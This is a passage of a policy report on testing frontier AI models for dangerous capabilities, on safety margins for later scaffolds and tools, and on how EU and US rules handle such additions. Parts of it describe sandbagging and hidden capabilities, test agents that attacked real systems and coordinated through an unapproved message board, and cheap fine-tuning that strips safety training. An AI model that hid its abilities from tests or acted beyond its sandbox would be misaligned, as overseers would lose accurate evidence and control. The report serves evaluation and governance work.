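Testing the agent itself avoids this error if the test records the model's tool calls as well as its text. The test should also include harmless tasks, because a model that rarely uses its tools will look safe. For example, when Cartagena and Teixeira encouraged DeepSeek V3.2 to use tools more, its share of runs without a forbidden call rose from 21% to 50%, mainly because the model, for unknown reasons, used tools less.

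Even a test of the complete agent covers only one configuration. A customer who deleted the safety instructions that helped GPT-5.2 could lose the benefit without changing the model or its tools.

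## How safety tests allow for later additions

Because a developer cannot test the configurations that customers and attackers will build after a release, it can test the model under conditions close to those they are likely to create, then allow for improvements that nobody has made yet. METR (2024) has published detailed guidelines for elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's full ability, but described them as educated guesses because it had not yet run a full evaluation that way. The guidelines are meant to produce a score that shows what the model could do with a moderate amount of further work, without the evaluator having to do all of that work.

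### The attacker and the budget

To test whether its new model could help a criminal group break into company networks, a developer first has to decide what sort of group to consider. Five people with $200,000 and six months can build a scaffold, buy computing time and try thousands of prompts. They can fine-tune the model only if they get hold of the weights or if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. Tests of open-weight models, and of closed models that somebody might steal, therefore have to include fine-tuning.

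Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, describes two kinds of attacker who might seek chemical or biological weapons. One is a person or group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The other is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. The same model might be of little use to the first and a great help to the second, who would notice its mistakes.

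The budget determines how long the model may work on each task. In a companion protocol, METR (2024) recommends a budget of at least twice what human labour on the task would cost. If a specialist would need eight hours at $100 an hour, the model should get at least $1,600 of computing. An evaluator who stops at $50 may record a failure on a task where a group with $200,000 could easily succeed.

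### A version that does not refuse

A group trying to misuse a model will look for ways around its refusals, so the evaluator needs to test a version that does not refuse. METR's guidelines treat refusals as a failure that should be fixed, and OpenAI's researchers did the same when they trained gpt-oss to stop refusing.

Outside testers depend on the developer for such a version. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a checklist posted on an online forum, recommends that developers share at least a "helpful-only" model, one not trained to refuse requests, and switch off the filters around it.

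METR also wants the model to have basic fine-tuning in following instructions, using tools and pursuing a goal. A model that keeps formatting tool requests incorrectly will fail because of a problem that an attacker could fix in a few hours.

### Practice tasks and accidental failures

The evaluator sets some tasks aside for the final test and uses the rest for practice. The model gets the best available tools and scaffold, including at least room to reason, a command line and a way to manage long tasks. The evaluator runs the practice tasks, reads what went wrong, fixes the most important causes and tries again. METR's guidelines allow the evaluator to stop after dealing with every major type of failure, or the five biggest if new ones keep appearing.

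How the evaluator treats a failure depends on its cause:

| Cause | Example | Treatment on the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental (METR's word is "spurious") | The scaffold cuts off part of the instructions, or the model submits an answer unchecked with plenty of budget left | Fix it and rerun the task, or count the run as a success |
| A real limit | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Let the failure stand if practice did not cure it |
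| A trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Fix it as if it were accidental, or try a general fix in practice and let any remaining failures stand |

An attentive person with no special expertise can usually spot and correct an accidental failure. These failures also tend to recur in the same form, and one fix works for almost any set of tasks. METR had not confirmed by experiment that failures fall into these groups.

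How an evaluator treats accidental failures can change the score noticeably. Suppose a model succeeds in 30 of 100 final runs, and 8 of the 70 failures are accidental. Counting those 8 as successes gives a score of 38%. Rerunning them gives about 33% if they succeed as often as the other 92 runs did. Counting them as successes takes less work and errs on the side of caution, but METR acknowledges that its procedure can overestimate a model if evaluators treat real failures as accidental.

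### The final test

After the final test, someone reads every failed run and writes down why it failed, so that an outside reviewer can check the reasons. METR lists several warning signs:

- The practice score is much higher than the final score, which suggests that the scaffold fits only the practice tasks.
- The model often fails easy tasks, which points to poor elicitation, or sometimes solves very hard ones, which may mean that a lucky guess is enough.
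- Scores on a single task swing wildly between runs. METR's example is 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10.
- The total falls after evaluators exclude or rerun some of the runs. Corrections for accidental failures should not lower it, so METR treats a significant fall as evidence that someone is gaming the test.

Finally, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. They do not have to rule out every possible improvement, since a team that tried 100 ideas might find one that worked. METR suggests checking the declaration later by having another team try to beat the score.

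Evaluators can run out of time before they can put a confident upper limit on a model's abilities. METR could not set one for OpenAI's o1 after about ten days with the model in 2024, because small changes to the scaffold had substantially raised its performance and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable.

### Working out a safety margin

Suppose the model scores 35% on the final test, and the developer has decided that a score of 50% calls for stronger safeguards. The developer thinks that better elicitation would add 10 points. It also expects new tools and scaffolds to add 8 points before the next test. The projected score is

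35 + 10 + 8 = 53%

The model is 15 points below the threshold but needs a margin of 18, so the developer should treat it as having crossed.

None of these numbers is exact. With 200 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the measured score runs from about 28% to 42%. The other two ranges in this table are assumptions for the example:

| Number | Estimate | Plausible range | Projected score across that range |
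|---|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 35 | 28 to 42 | 46 to 60 |
| Gain from better elicitation | 10 | 0 to 20 | 43 to 63 |
| Gain before the next test | 8 | 0 to 16 | 45 to 61 |

Uncertainty in any one of the numbers is enough to change the decision. METR ran its 2024 scaffolding experiment partly to inform such margins, but the result was about as uncertain as the last row of the table.

If the three errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, their standard deviations of 3.4, 5 and 4 points combine to

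√(3.4² + 5² + 4²) ≈ 7.2 points

The chance that the true figure will exceed 50% before the next test is then about 66%. The highest measured score the developer can accept depends on how confident it wants to be of staying below that threshold. It could accept a score of up to 32% if it wanted 50% confidence, but only about 20% if it wanted 95%, the level METR's protocol uses as an example. Under that protocol, evaluators who cannot reach the required confidence run the tasks again or treat the model as above the threshold. Without any allowance for later gains, the model would pass the 95% check, because even the top of its interval is 42%.

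The sum also assumes that the two gains don't overlap. If better elicitation and next season's tools would fix some of the same failures, the total will be lower. An overlap of four points would bring it down to 49%. The errors in the two forecasts may also be related, because a breakthrough in scaffolding could make both too low.

The developer can shrink the margin by testing sooner. If the eight points build up evenly over six months, a test after three months has to allow for only four of them, and the projection falls to 49%. That still leaves about a 44% chance that the true figure is above the threshold. Alternatively, the developer could spend more on elicitation now, which would replace its least certain estimate with a measurement.

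Since a percentage point means different things on different tests, METR's protocol sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person, with each level covering tasks four times as long as the one before. The evaluator averages the success rate at each level and adds up the averages to get L. Then

horizon in hours = 4^L ÷ 60

A model that solves 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks at the first five levels, and none above them, has an L of 3.34 and a horizon of 1.7 hours. An allowance of half a level doubles the horizon, whatever the starting point. In 2024 METR thought a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe by acting autonomously, even if its developer scaled it up fourfold. Leading models have since passed a one-hour horizon. METR had not tested whether the measure rises smoothly as models improve.

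The threshold is uncertain too, since no experiment shows that danger begins at 50%. METR advises setting thresholds very cautiously at first. If a model crosses one, METR suggests that the developer's best option will often be to pause and build a more thorough test before paying for expensive safeguards. It also warns that a developer under pressure could design the new test to produce the result the developer wants.

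### When to test again

A margin covers a limited period, so assessors have to specify when it expires. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a comprehensive assessment after either six months of accumulated post-training enhancements or a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines training computation with how efficiently the developer uses it. The time limit had previously been three months, but Anthropic found that this pushed its teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods.

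The time and money needed for testing explain the problem. METR designed its protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. A team that repeated the assessment every three months would spend about a third of its time on it.

A fixed schedule can also miss sudden changes. In the example, a free scaffold that raised scores by 12 points in its first week would exceed the eight points allowed for six months. The developer could therefore also retest after events such as adding a powerful tool, opening a fine-tuning service, loosening a filter or learning that someone has got much better performance from a similar model.

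### What the developers' frameworks require

Anthropic's policy once called for spending 1% of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer below the danger threshold. In October 2024, the company replaced these numerical rules with general requirements to match the effort attackers would probably make and to estimate informally how later research would affect the results. It explained that specific methods go out of date and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to set an exact buffer size.

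Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The first version had committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations alone. For the more serious dangers, it recommends that developers show that attackers could not do catastrophic harm even with stolen or modified weights, which would cover fine-tuning by a thief.

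Version 3.4 took effect in July and was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic (2026). It sets no numerical margin and does not specify how good the scaffold in a test must be. It requires a Risk Report every three to six months, with evidence about each model's abilities and safeguards. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Both requirements are triggered by the model, so analysis of a better scaffold for an existing model could wait until the next regular report.

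OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for tests that approximate what the expected attacker could get out of a model. The tests should use a version of the model that rarely refuses and the best scaffolds available, plus fine-tuning if the company plans to release the weights. The framework treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use, because scaffolds and techniques keep improving. It tells assessors to take this uncertainty into account but does not quantify it.

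In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach. By August the company was rewriting it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The April 2025 version appears to be the latest OpenAI has published, so the lower-bound statement still stands, though the rewrite could change it.

*Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes a September update to Google DeepMind's framework that introduced tracked tiers below the critical levels for misalignment and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A lower tier can work like a safety margin, because the developer starts to pay closer attention before a model reaches the critical level. This doesn't require forecasting how many points a model will gain, but someone still has to decide how far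 below the critical level to set the tier.

All three companies leave a great deal to their own judgment. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The researchers argued that thresholds should include safety margins, and that better scaffolds can require new safeguards even if the model stays the same. They scored only the written frameworks, which may differ from what the companies do and have changed since.

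### Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

A company can act before a test is conclusive, as OpenAI did with its Astra model. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, its framework's threshold for the most dangerous hacking ability. OpenAI then ran more evaluations and began to strengthen its safeguards.

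On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says this means the model can, "with the right tools and access", find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was therefore judging the model together with additions that an attacker might make. Waiting for certainty before acting would have delayed its response by more than three weeks.

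Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) follows much of the order that METR recommends. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it starts with who might do harm and how. It then assesses the model against the critical level and the lower tracked one, before covering independent outside tests and the possibility that the model underperformed on purpose. Elicitation has its own section. Google had already limited who could use the model. On 30 September, Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google was withholding it from the public for the time being.

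### What published evaluations leave out

Anyone adding a margin to a published score has to know how the evaluators got that score. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) checked how often academic papers provide this information. They found 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluated language models, in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming.

Only 18.4% of the papers examined in full stated when the tests took place. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% stated whether it was on or off, and 2.2% of abstracts did. Yet about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A doctor might read that AI fails at diagnosis when the researchers had tested one cheap model without tools or reasoning.

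Many of the models were also out of date when researchers tested them. The typical paper's model was 10.5 points behind the best one available at the time, on an index where GPT-5 scores 150. For comparison, 7.9 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the later and larger Claude Opus 4.5. The typical gap was 3.5 points among the 746 papers that stated their test date and used a model with a score on the index, so the larger figure depends partly on estimated dates.

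Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how small handicaps might compound. If nine settings each reduced a model's performance by 5%, the model would show 63% of what it can do. At 10% each, it would show 39%. They acknowledge that their calculation simplifies by assuming the settings act independently.

Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the evaluations, so nobody knows how many conclusions would change with a better setup. Most of the papers are not safety assessments by developers, who may report more. Still, a regulator or company that relies on such a paper often can't tell whether the model had tools or how old the result is. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for authors and suggest that journals enforce it and funders require it.

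### Too many combinations to test

Even a few additions produce more combinations than evaluators can test. Evaluators can avoid most of that work by testing the strongest combination they can build. If the model stays far below the threshold with that combination, it probably will with weaker ones too. It is hard to know which combination is strongest, since that varies from model to model.

Monitoring can reveal combinations that the evaluators didn't think of. A company that runs the model on its own servers can see which tools customers attach and look for signs of misuse. It cannot do this for open-weight models that other people run, or for the parts of a customer's software that send it no data.

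Under staged access, only selected users can build things with the model at first. They may discover a powerful combination of model and tools while the developer can still hold back a wider release. But a few hundred vetted organisations will not try everything that criminals would. Retesting can cover a dangerous new scaffold, but only after somebody has found out about it.

### Margins that depend on judgment

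In the worked example, a developer eager to release its model could estimate the gain from better elicitation at 6 points instead of 10. The projection would then be 49%, and no outsider could prove the estimate wrong. *Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that evaluators openly state and defend such assumptions, including the assumption that they brought out the model's full ability. If that assumption is false, a dangerous model can pass the test.

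Developers could also fix the threshold, the margin and the required confidence before they see the score. METR wants a protocol that developers can specify ahead of time and outsiders can audit. But many of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions.

Retesting checks the forecasts. A developer that predicts a gain of 8 points three times and measures about 15 each time should use a bigger margin. But a developer gets only a few such comparisons a year, and each concerns a different model. Monitoring can also reveal that a margin was too small, when someone does something with the model that the developer thought impossible. By then the harm may already have happened, and staged access can only limit how many people could cause it.

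### Models that underperform on purpose

A model may do worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. A margin gives little protection against this, since an 18-point margin is too small if the model hides 30 points of ability.

METR suggests, but does not firmly require, checking the elicitation procedure on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to act less capable unless its input contains a particular password. Evaluators test the model without the password. If they still get the full score, their procedure can bring out at least that kind of hidden ability. A model that hid its ability by its own strategy might be harder to unlock than one trained to respond to a password.

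One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic can argue for this but cannot prove it. The report lists among its limitations that the models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

If a model held back on a test, repeating the same test would probably produce the same low score, so a useful retest has to change something, for example by fine-tuning the model on good solutions. Monitoring can help if the model does something in ordinary use that it failed to do in the test, but it wouldn't reveal this if the model held back there too. Staged access would at least limit how many people and systems the model could reach if it later stopped holding back.

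### Realistic tests that cause harm

Giving a model realistic tools makes a test more accurate but also more dangerous, as the attacks by agents in OpenAI's and AISI's cyber evaluations showed in July 2026. Evaluators who isolate a test from the internet lose some of that realism. They could compensate with a larger safety margin, but they would have to guess how large to make it.

After its incident, OpenAI tightened security in its research environments and expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Constantin reported that the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described sandboxes during research, close monitoring during internal use, and further protections once outsiders can use the model.

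Monitoring can stop a run, but it can't take back an email or repair a server that the agent has already damaged, so it works best together with limits on what the agent can reach. Staged access can restore some of the realism those limits remove by letting a security company try the model on its own network, with permission and with staff ready to intervene. This only partly substitutes for a test on the open internet, because the company's staff will not behave like criminals. Retesting adds to the danger, because every realistic test is another chance for an agent to get out. A developer therefore has reason to start each new model in a closed environment and connect it to the internet only if the first results are inconclusive.

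## European Union rules on later additions

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires developers of the most advanced models to keep assessing and reducing a model's dangers after its release, including those that come from new tools or further training. A voluntary code of practice describes in detail how a company can meet this requirement.

### Which models the duties cover

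The AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and stricter rules for those "with systemic risk". The stricter rules apply to a model if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has such capabilities. The Commission can also decide to apply the stricter rules to a model.

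The company that puts such a model on the EU market is its provider and must test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Releasing the weights under an open licence does not remove these duties. Adding filters does not remove them either, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage a systemic risk, not as proof that there is none.

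A provider's own fine-tuning counts towards the 10^25 threshold. If a provider used 9 × 10^24 operations to train a model and later uses another 2 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. Giving the model a browser or a scaffold does not raise the count, however much it improves the model.

A model can fall under the Act even if its developer never releases it to the public, as Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. Under the guidelines, a model counts as on the market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a service it provides to others.

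### A voluntary code with legal effects

Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but they must comply with the Act either way. Signatories can show compliance by following the Code, and the Commission then concentrates on checking that they follow it. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's. It can expect more requests for information, including about changes to its models.

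The Georgetown University research centre CSET (2025) wrote that signatories to the Code of Practice get a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume they comply. But under the Commission's guidelines, only compliance with formal technical standards, which would eventually replace the Code, earns that presumption. Signing therefore makes it easier for a company to show that it complies, but the Commission can still find that it broke the law. CSET reported that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral had voiced support for the Code, while Meta had said it would not sign.

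The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models itself and order changes or a recall. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Enforcement for general-purpose models began on schedule, but a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the rules for certain high-risk AI systems will now apply from December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products from August 2028.

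For models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply. The guidelines treat a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model, so the 2027 deadline may also apply to a tool that a provider adds to one of these models today.

### How the Code treats additions

The Code's rules on dangerous capabilities are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Under its glossary, one model may have many versions, including "versions with access to different tools" and versions with different safeguards. A risk assessment has to cover all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any widely used versions. On this definition, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 would probably be two versions of one model, so an assessment of Fable alone would be incomplete.

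The chapter applies to models, not to the systems that other companies build with them. But a provider must consider what software people will put around the model and how much inference compute they will have, as far as these are reasonably foreseeable. Appendix 1.3.3 lists the degree of human oversight and access to tools, computing power, other AI models and physical systems among the possible sources of risk.

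Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation. Testers must at least match two things:

- They must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario they are assessing. If criminals could fine-tune it or build a good scaffold, the testers have to do so too.
- They must match the expected use, with equivalent scaffolds and tools. This includes integrations that the provider is planning or considering. It also includes integrations that people already use with similar models, if the provider knows of them and cannot rule out the same use of its own model.

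A provider should therefore test its model with a browser if rival models have browsers and its own might get one, even if the first release has none.

Next, the provider compares the results with risk tiers it defined in advance, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Measure 4.1 requires this comparison to include a safety margin that accounts for later improvements in capability, tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, and safeguards that someone might bypass or disable.

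The chapter gives no number for the margin. The 18-point margin in the earlier example covers only the first two items, so the developer in it would still have to allow for its safeguards failing. Measure 7.2 requires the provider to explain its margin in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the provider's reasons for calling the risk acceptable would no longer hold.

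### Adding a browser and code execution

Suppose a provider released a chat model in March and wants to add web browsing and code execution in September. Before the release, it tested the model on hacking tasks without tools, and the model scored 20%. The provider added a margin of 15 points and judged the risk acceptable because the projected score of 35% was below its next risk tier, which it had set at 50%.

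In September, a quick test with the new tools gives 41%. Adding the same margin gives 56%, which is above the tier. Measure 7.6 requires the provider to update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification "has been materially undermined". Such grounds include a material change in capabilities, propensities or affordances through further post-training, additional tools or more inference compute. This provider clearly has to update its report.

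The answer is less clear if the provider had already tested with similar tools in March. Say the model scored 32% then and 33% in September. The provider could argue that its justification still stands because it already covered a model with tools. But the measure lists a material change in affordances as a ground in itself for updating, and giving a chat model the ability to run code is certainly such a change. Updating would be safer. It should not take long, because the provider may reuse any part of the old assessment that is still appropriate.

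An update requires the full assessment process, which has four steps:

1. The provider identifies the risks again. A browser exposes the model to text written by strangers, and code execution lets it act on what it reads.
2. It analyses each risk, with new tests where the old ones no longer apply, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Qualified outside evaluators normally have to run tests as well.
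3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin.
4. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It might cut the code environment off from the network or offer the tools only to vetted customers.

How much of the March assessment the provider can keep depends on what the tools affect:

| Part of the March assessment | Can the provider reuse it in September? |
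|---|---|
| Hacking test without tools | No, since the tools more than doubled the score |
| Test of whether the model can manipulate people in conversation | Perhaps, unless the browser lets the model research the people it talks to |
| Test of the filter on users' requests | Only partly, because harmful instructions can now arrive in a web page |
| Protection of the weights against theft | Mostly, if the code environment has no connection to the servers that hold them |

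Because the provider is making this change deliberately, Measure 7.6 requires it to complete the assessment and the updated report before it releases the tools. This order fits with Measure 4.2, which lets a provider proceed only if it has found the risks acceptable. In September, the provider has made that finding only for the model without tools. The order also matters in practice because withdrawing a browser after release would not undo what agents had already done with it.

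The rule can delay a release by weeks. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most kinds of evaluation. After approving the update internally, the provider has five business days to give it to the AI Office. If the Office believes the provider is acting in good faith, it can allow up to 15 more business days in exchange for an interim report. The extension applies only to handing over the report, so the assessment still has to come first. The provider does not need the Office's approval to release the tools.

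The deadline is looser if customers connect the same tools themselves. The provider may still have to update its report, because a material change in how people use the model is also a listed ground for an update. But it has "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the change, which the chapter does not define in days. Attackers could use a powerful free scaffold for weeks before the provider finished reassessing the model.

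### The one-third guideline

Another company that modifies a model can become a provider, with its own legal duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change, the company generally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original model, a threshold close to the 30% in California's SB 1047.

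For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold for later modifications is 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning it with 10^22 operations falls short by a factor of 1,000. Adding a scaffold, a browser or a database uses no training compute, so these additions can never reach the threshold.

The guidelines note that training compute is typically proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of training examples. A modifier who trains the same model has the same number of weights, so one third of the compute means roughly one third as much training data. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to fine-tune missing biology back into their filtered models, they used 305 million tokens, compared with 550 billion in the original training. That is about 0.06%, or 600 times less than one third. (Those models were far too small to count as systemic risks, but the ratio shows how much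 training the guideline has in mind.)

Developers often keep their training compute secret. If a modifier cannot find out or estimate it for a systemic-risk model, the threshold becomes one third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Oddly, modifiers of very large models get a much higher threshold if they know the original compute. If the original took 3 × 10^26 operations, a modifier who knows this may use up to 10^26, about 30 times as much as one who can't find out or estimate it.

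Anyone whose changes to a systemic-risk model exceed the threshold must notify the Commission and meet all the systemic-risk duties for the modified version. The Commission says that few modifications may currently reach the threshold, and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

Customers who fine-tune a model through its developer's service are harder to classify. The guidelines suggest that control of the weights may be important in deciding who modified the model. In OpenAI's 2023 fine-tuning service, customers supplied the data but never received the weights, so the Commission might treat OpenAI as the modifier. The fine-tuned version would then be part of OpenAI's model, and OpenAI would be responsible for it however little compute the fine-tuning used.

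### The case for a compute threshold

A company can estimate training compute before it starts work, and the guidelines allow an error of up to 30%. The alternative, testing for dangerous capabilities, takes specialists, money and time.

Most modifiers also have no reason to run such tests. A bank that fine-tunes a model on 500 customer questions is unlikely to make it better at designing weapons. If every such modification made the modifier a provider, thousands of companies would have to write Model Reports and the AI Office would have to read them. The threshold is relative to the size of the original model, so it does not penalise people for working with small ones.

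The guidelines also leave the original provider responsible for smaller changes. They justify the one-third threshold partly on the ground that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the systemic risk, which implies that the provider should consider smaller ones. The Code likewise requires providers to use fine-tuning in their tests where attackers could do so, and to make their safeguards robust enough against fine-tuning attacks, given how they release the model.

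### The case against it

The main objection to judging changes by training compute is that a dangerous change can require little or none. Qi and colleagues undid most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training for less than 20 cents. A scaffold can make an attack affordable without any training. The Commission itself calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and says it will keep looking for other criteria.

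The guidelines' method of counting compute leaves another gap. When someone trains a model to imitate a stronger one, the compute used to train the stronger model does not count. Kaunismaa and colleagues used this kind of training to make an open-weight model better at dangerous chemistry. A modifier who does the same can benefit from the stronger model's enormous training run while counting only its own small one.

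The experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security Chapter also consider compute a poor test of which models belong in the strictest class. They wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They asked the Commission to consider raising the threshold or adding measures of capability. Raising the threshold would also raise the cutoff for modifiers who don't know the original model's compute, because their cutoff is a third of the threshold.

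The threshold is a sensible way to decide which modifiers should have to write reports, but it depends on the original provider having tested the modifications that fall below it. This works best when the provider keeps the weights private and can see or block what customers do, and worst when the weights are open. If someone removes an open-weight model's refusals and publishes the result, the original provider can revise its report but cannot recall the copy, and the person who made the copy is probably far below the threshold.

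The Commission has some room to act in such a case, because the guidelines are not binding, describe the one-third figure as "indicative" and provide for case-by-case assessment. But they do not explain when a smaller modification would count as significant. They do explain exceptions to the compute figure used for the separate question of whether a model is general-purpose. Depending on its actual abilities, a model can qualify below that figure or fail to qualify above it.

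### How much depends on "materially"

The chapter's glossary defines "appropriate" and "state of the art", but not "materially" or "reasonably foreseeable". The provider first decides whether a change is material, and it has a commercial reason to decide that it isn't.

Small changes are the hardest to judge because their effects can add up. Suppose a provider adds a search tool, then a longer time limit, then a better scaffold, and each raises the model's hacking score by four points. The provider might call each change immaterial, even though together they use up 12 points of a 15-point margin.

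The chapter also requires an updated report at least every six months, but only for a provider's most capable models, and not if their capabilities, propensities and affordances "have not changed". That exception omits the word "materially", so small additions would be enough to require a report. A provider can also skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

The conditions that a provider lists under Measure 7.2 can also make the word more precise. If the provider reports that the risk is acceptable only while the model has no network access, adding a browser plainly calls for an update. If it lists only "significant changes in deployment", it can more easily argue that no update is needed. The AI Office can ask for clearer wording, and under the chapter, signatories are to interpret its measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic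 risk.

What counts as "reasonably foreseeable" changes as people learn more. In 2026 no provider could credibly claim that browsing or code execution was hard to foresee. Before July, a provider might have made that claim about hundreds of test agents coordinating an attack through an unapproved message board, but the argument is much weaker since the attack on Hugging Face. The chapter also lists serious incidents involving similar models as another reason to update a report.

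Official guidance could settle some of these questions. A word-by-word analysis of Measure 7.6 would help a provider decide whether a new tool is a material change. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) analyses another of the Code's commitments in this way and turns it into a checklist. That commitment is about who inside a company is responsible for risk, so the report does not help with decisions about material changes.

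### Evidence of compliance

Outsiders see little of how signatories apply these rules. The AI Office gets essentially unredacted Model Reports, but companies only have to publish summaries, and only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. If a signatory loosened a filter, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology safeguards, the public might never learn whether the company had reassessed the model first.

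In July 2026 OpenAI outlined how its safety work fits the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Such an account shows how a company interprets the rules, but it is weak evidence that the company follows them when a release is urgent.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions about their duties to test models and reduce risks. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

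Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the EU AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter had wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit. A team of 36 can examine a few Model Reports closely, but it would struggle to independently check whether each new tool or scaffold was a material change.

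The Hugging Face attack also raised doubts about how quickly the EU learns of problems. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. The Code gives a signatory five days to report a serious cyberattack after it learns that its model was involved, so his complaint does not establish that OpenAI broke the Code.

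Researchers who have studied the rules mostly criticise them for leaving so much to the companies. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers test for biological dangers in such different ways that their results are hard to compare. Evaluations have also focused on the standard public release and covered versions for trusted users less consistently. That is a serious weakness for later additions, because trusted users often get the version with the fewest safeguards.

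Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that giving regulators more access will not be enough. A provider also decides what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and nothing requires it to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would reveal such choices without dictating them. For a new browser tool, the provider might have to state that it chose not to test the tool with a fine-tuned version of the model, and the AI Office could then ask why.

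The EU may come to inspect AI companies more closely. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies, and the AI Office has used the European Commission's *Call for participants* to ask experts for advice on embedded evaluations. Inspectors inside a company could see a new tool before its release and ask whether anyone had reassessed the model. At present, the Office depends mainly on the provider to recognise that a change is material and report it.

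## United States law on later additions

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act, so its binding rules on later additions come from the states. In 2024, California's governor vetoed the strictest state bill, SB 1047. California then passed a milder law, which New York and Illinois used as a template.

### SB 1047 in March 2024

Early drafts of SB 1047 held a developer responsible for what other people might turn its model into. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes the version of 20 March. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included helping to create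 a weapon that causes mass casualties and causing $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A capability counted as hazardous only if the harm would be much more difficult to cause without the model.

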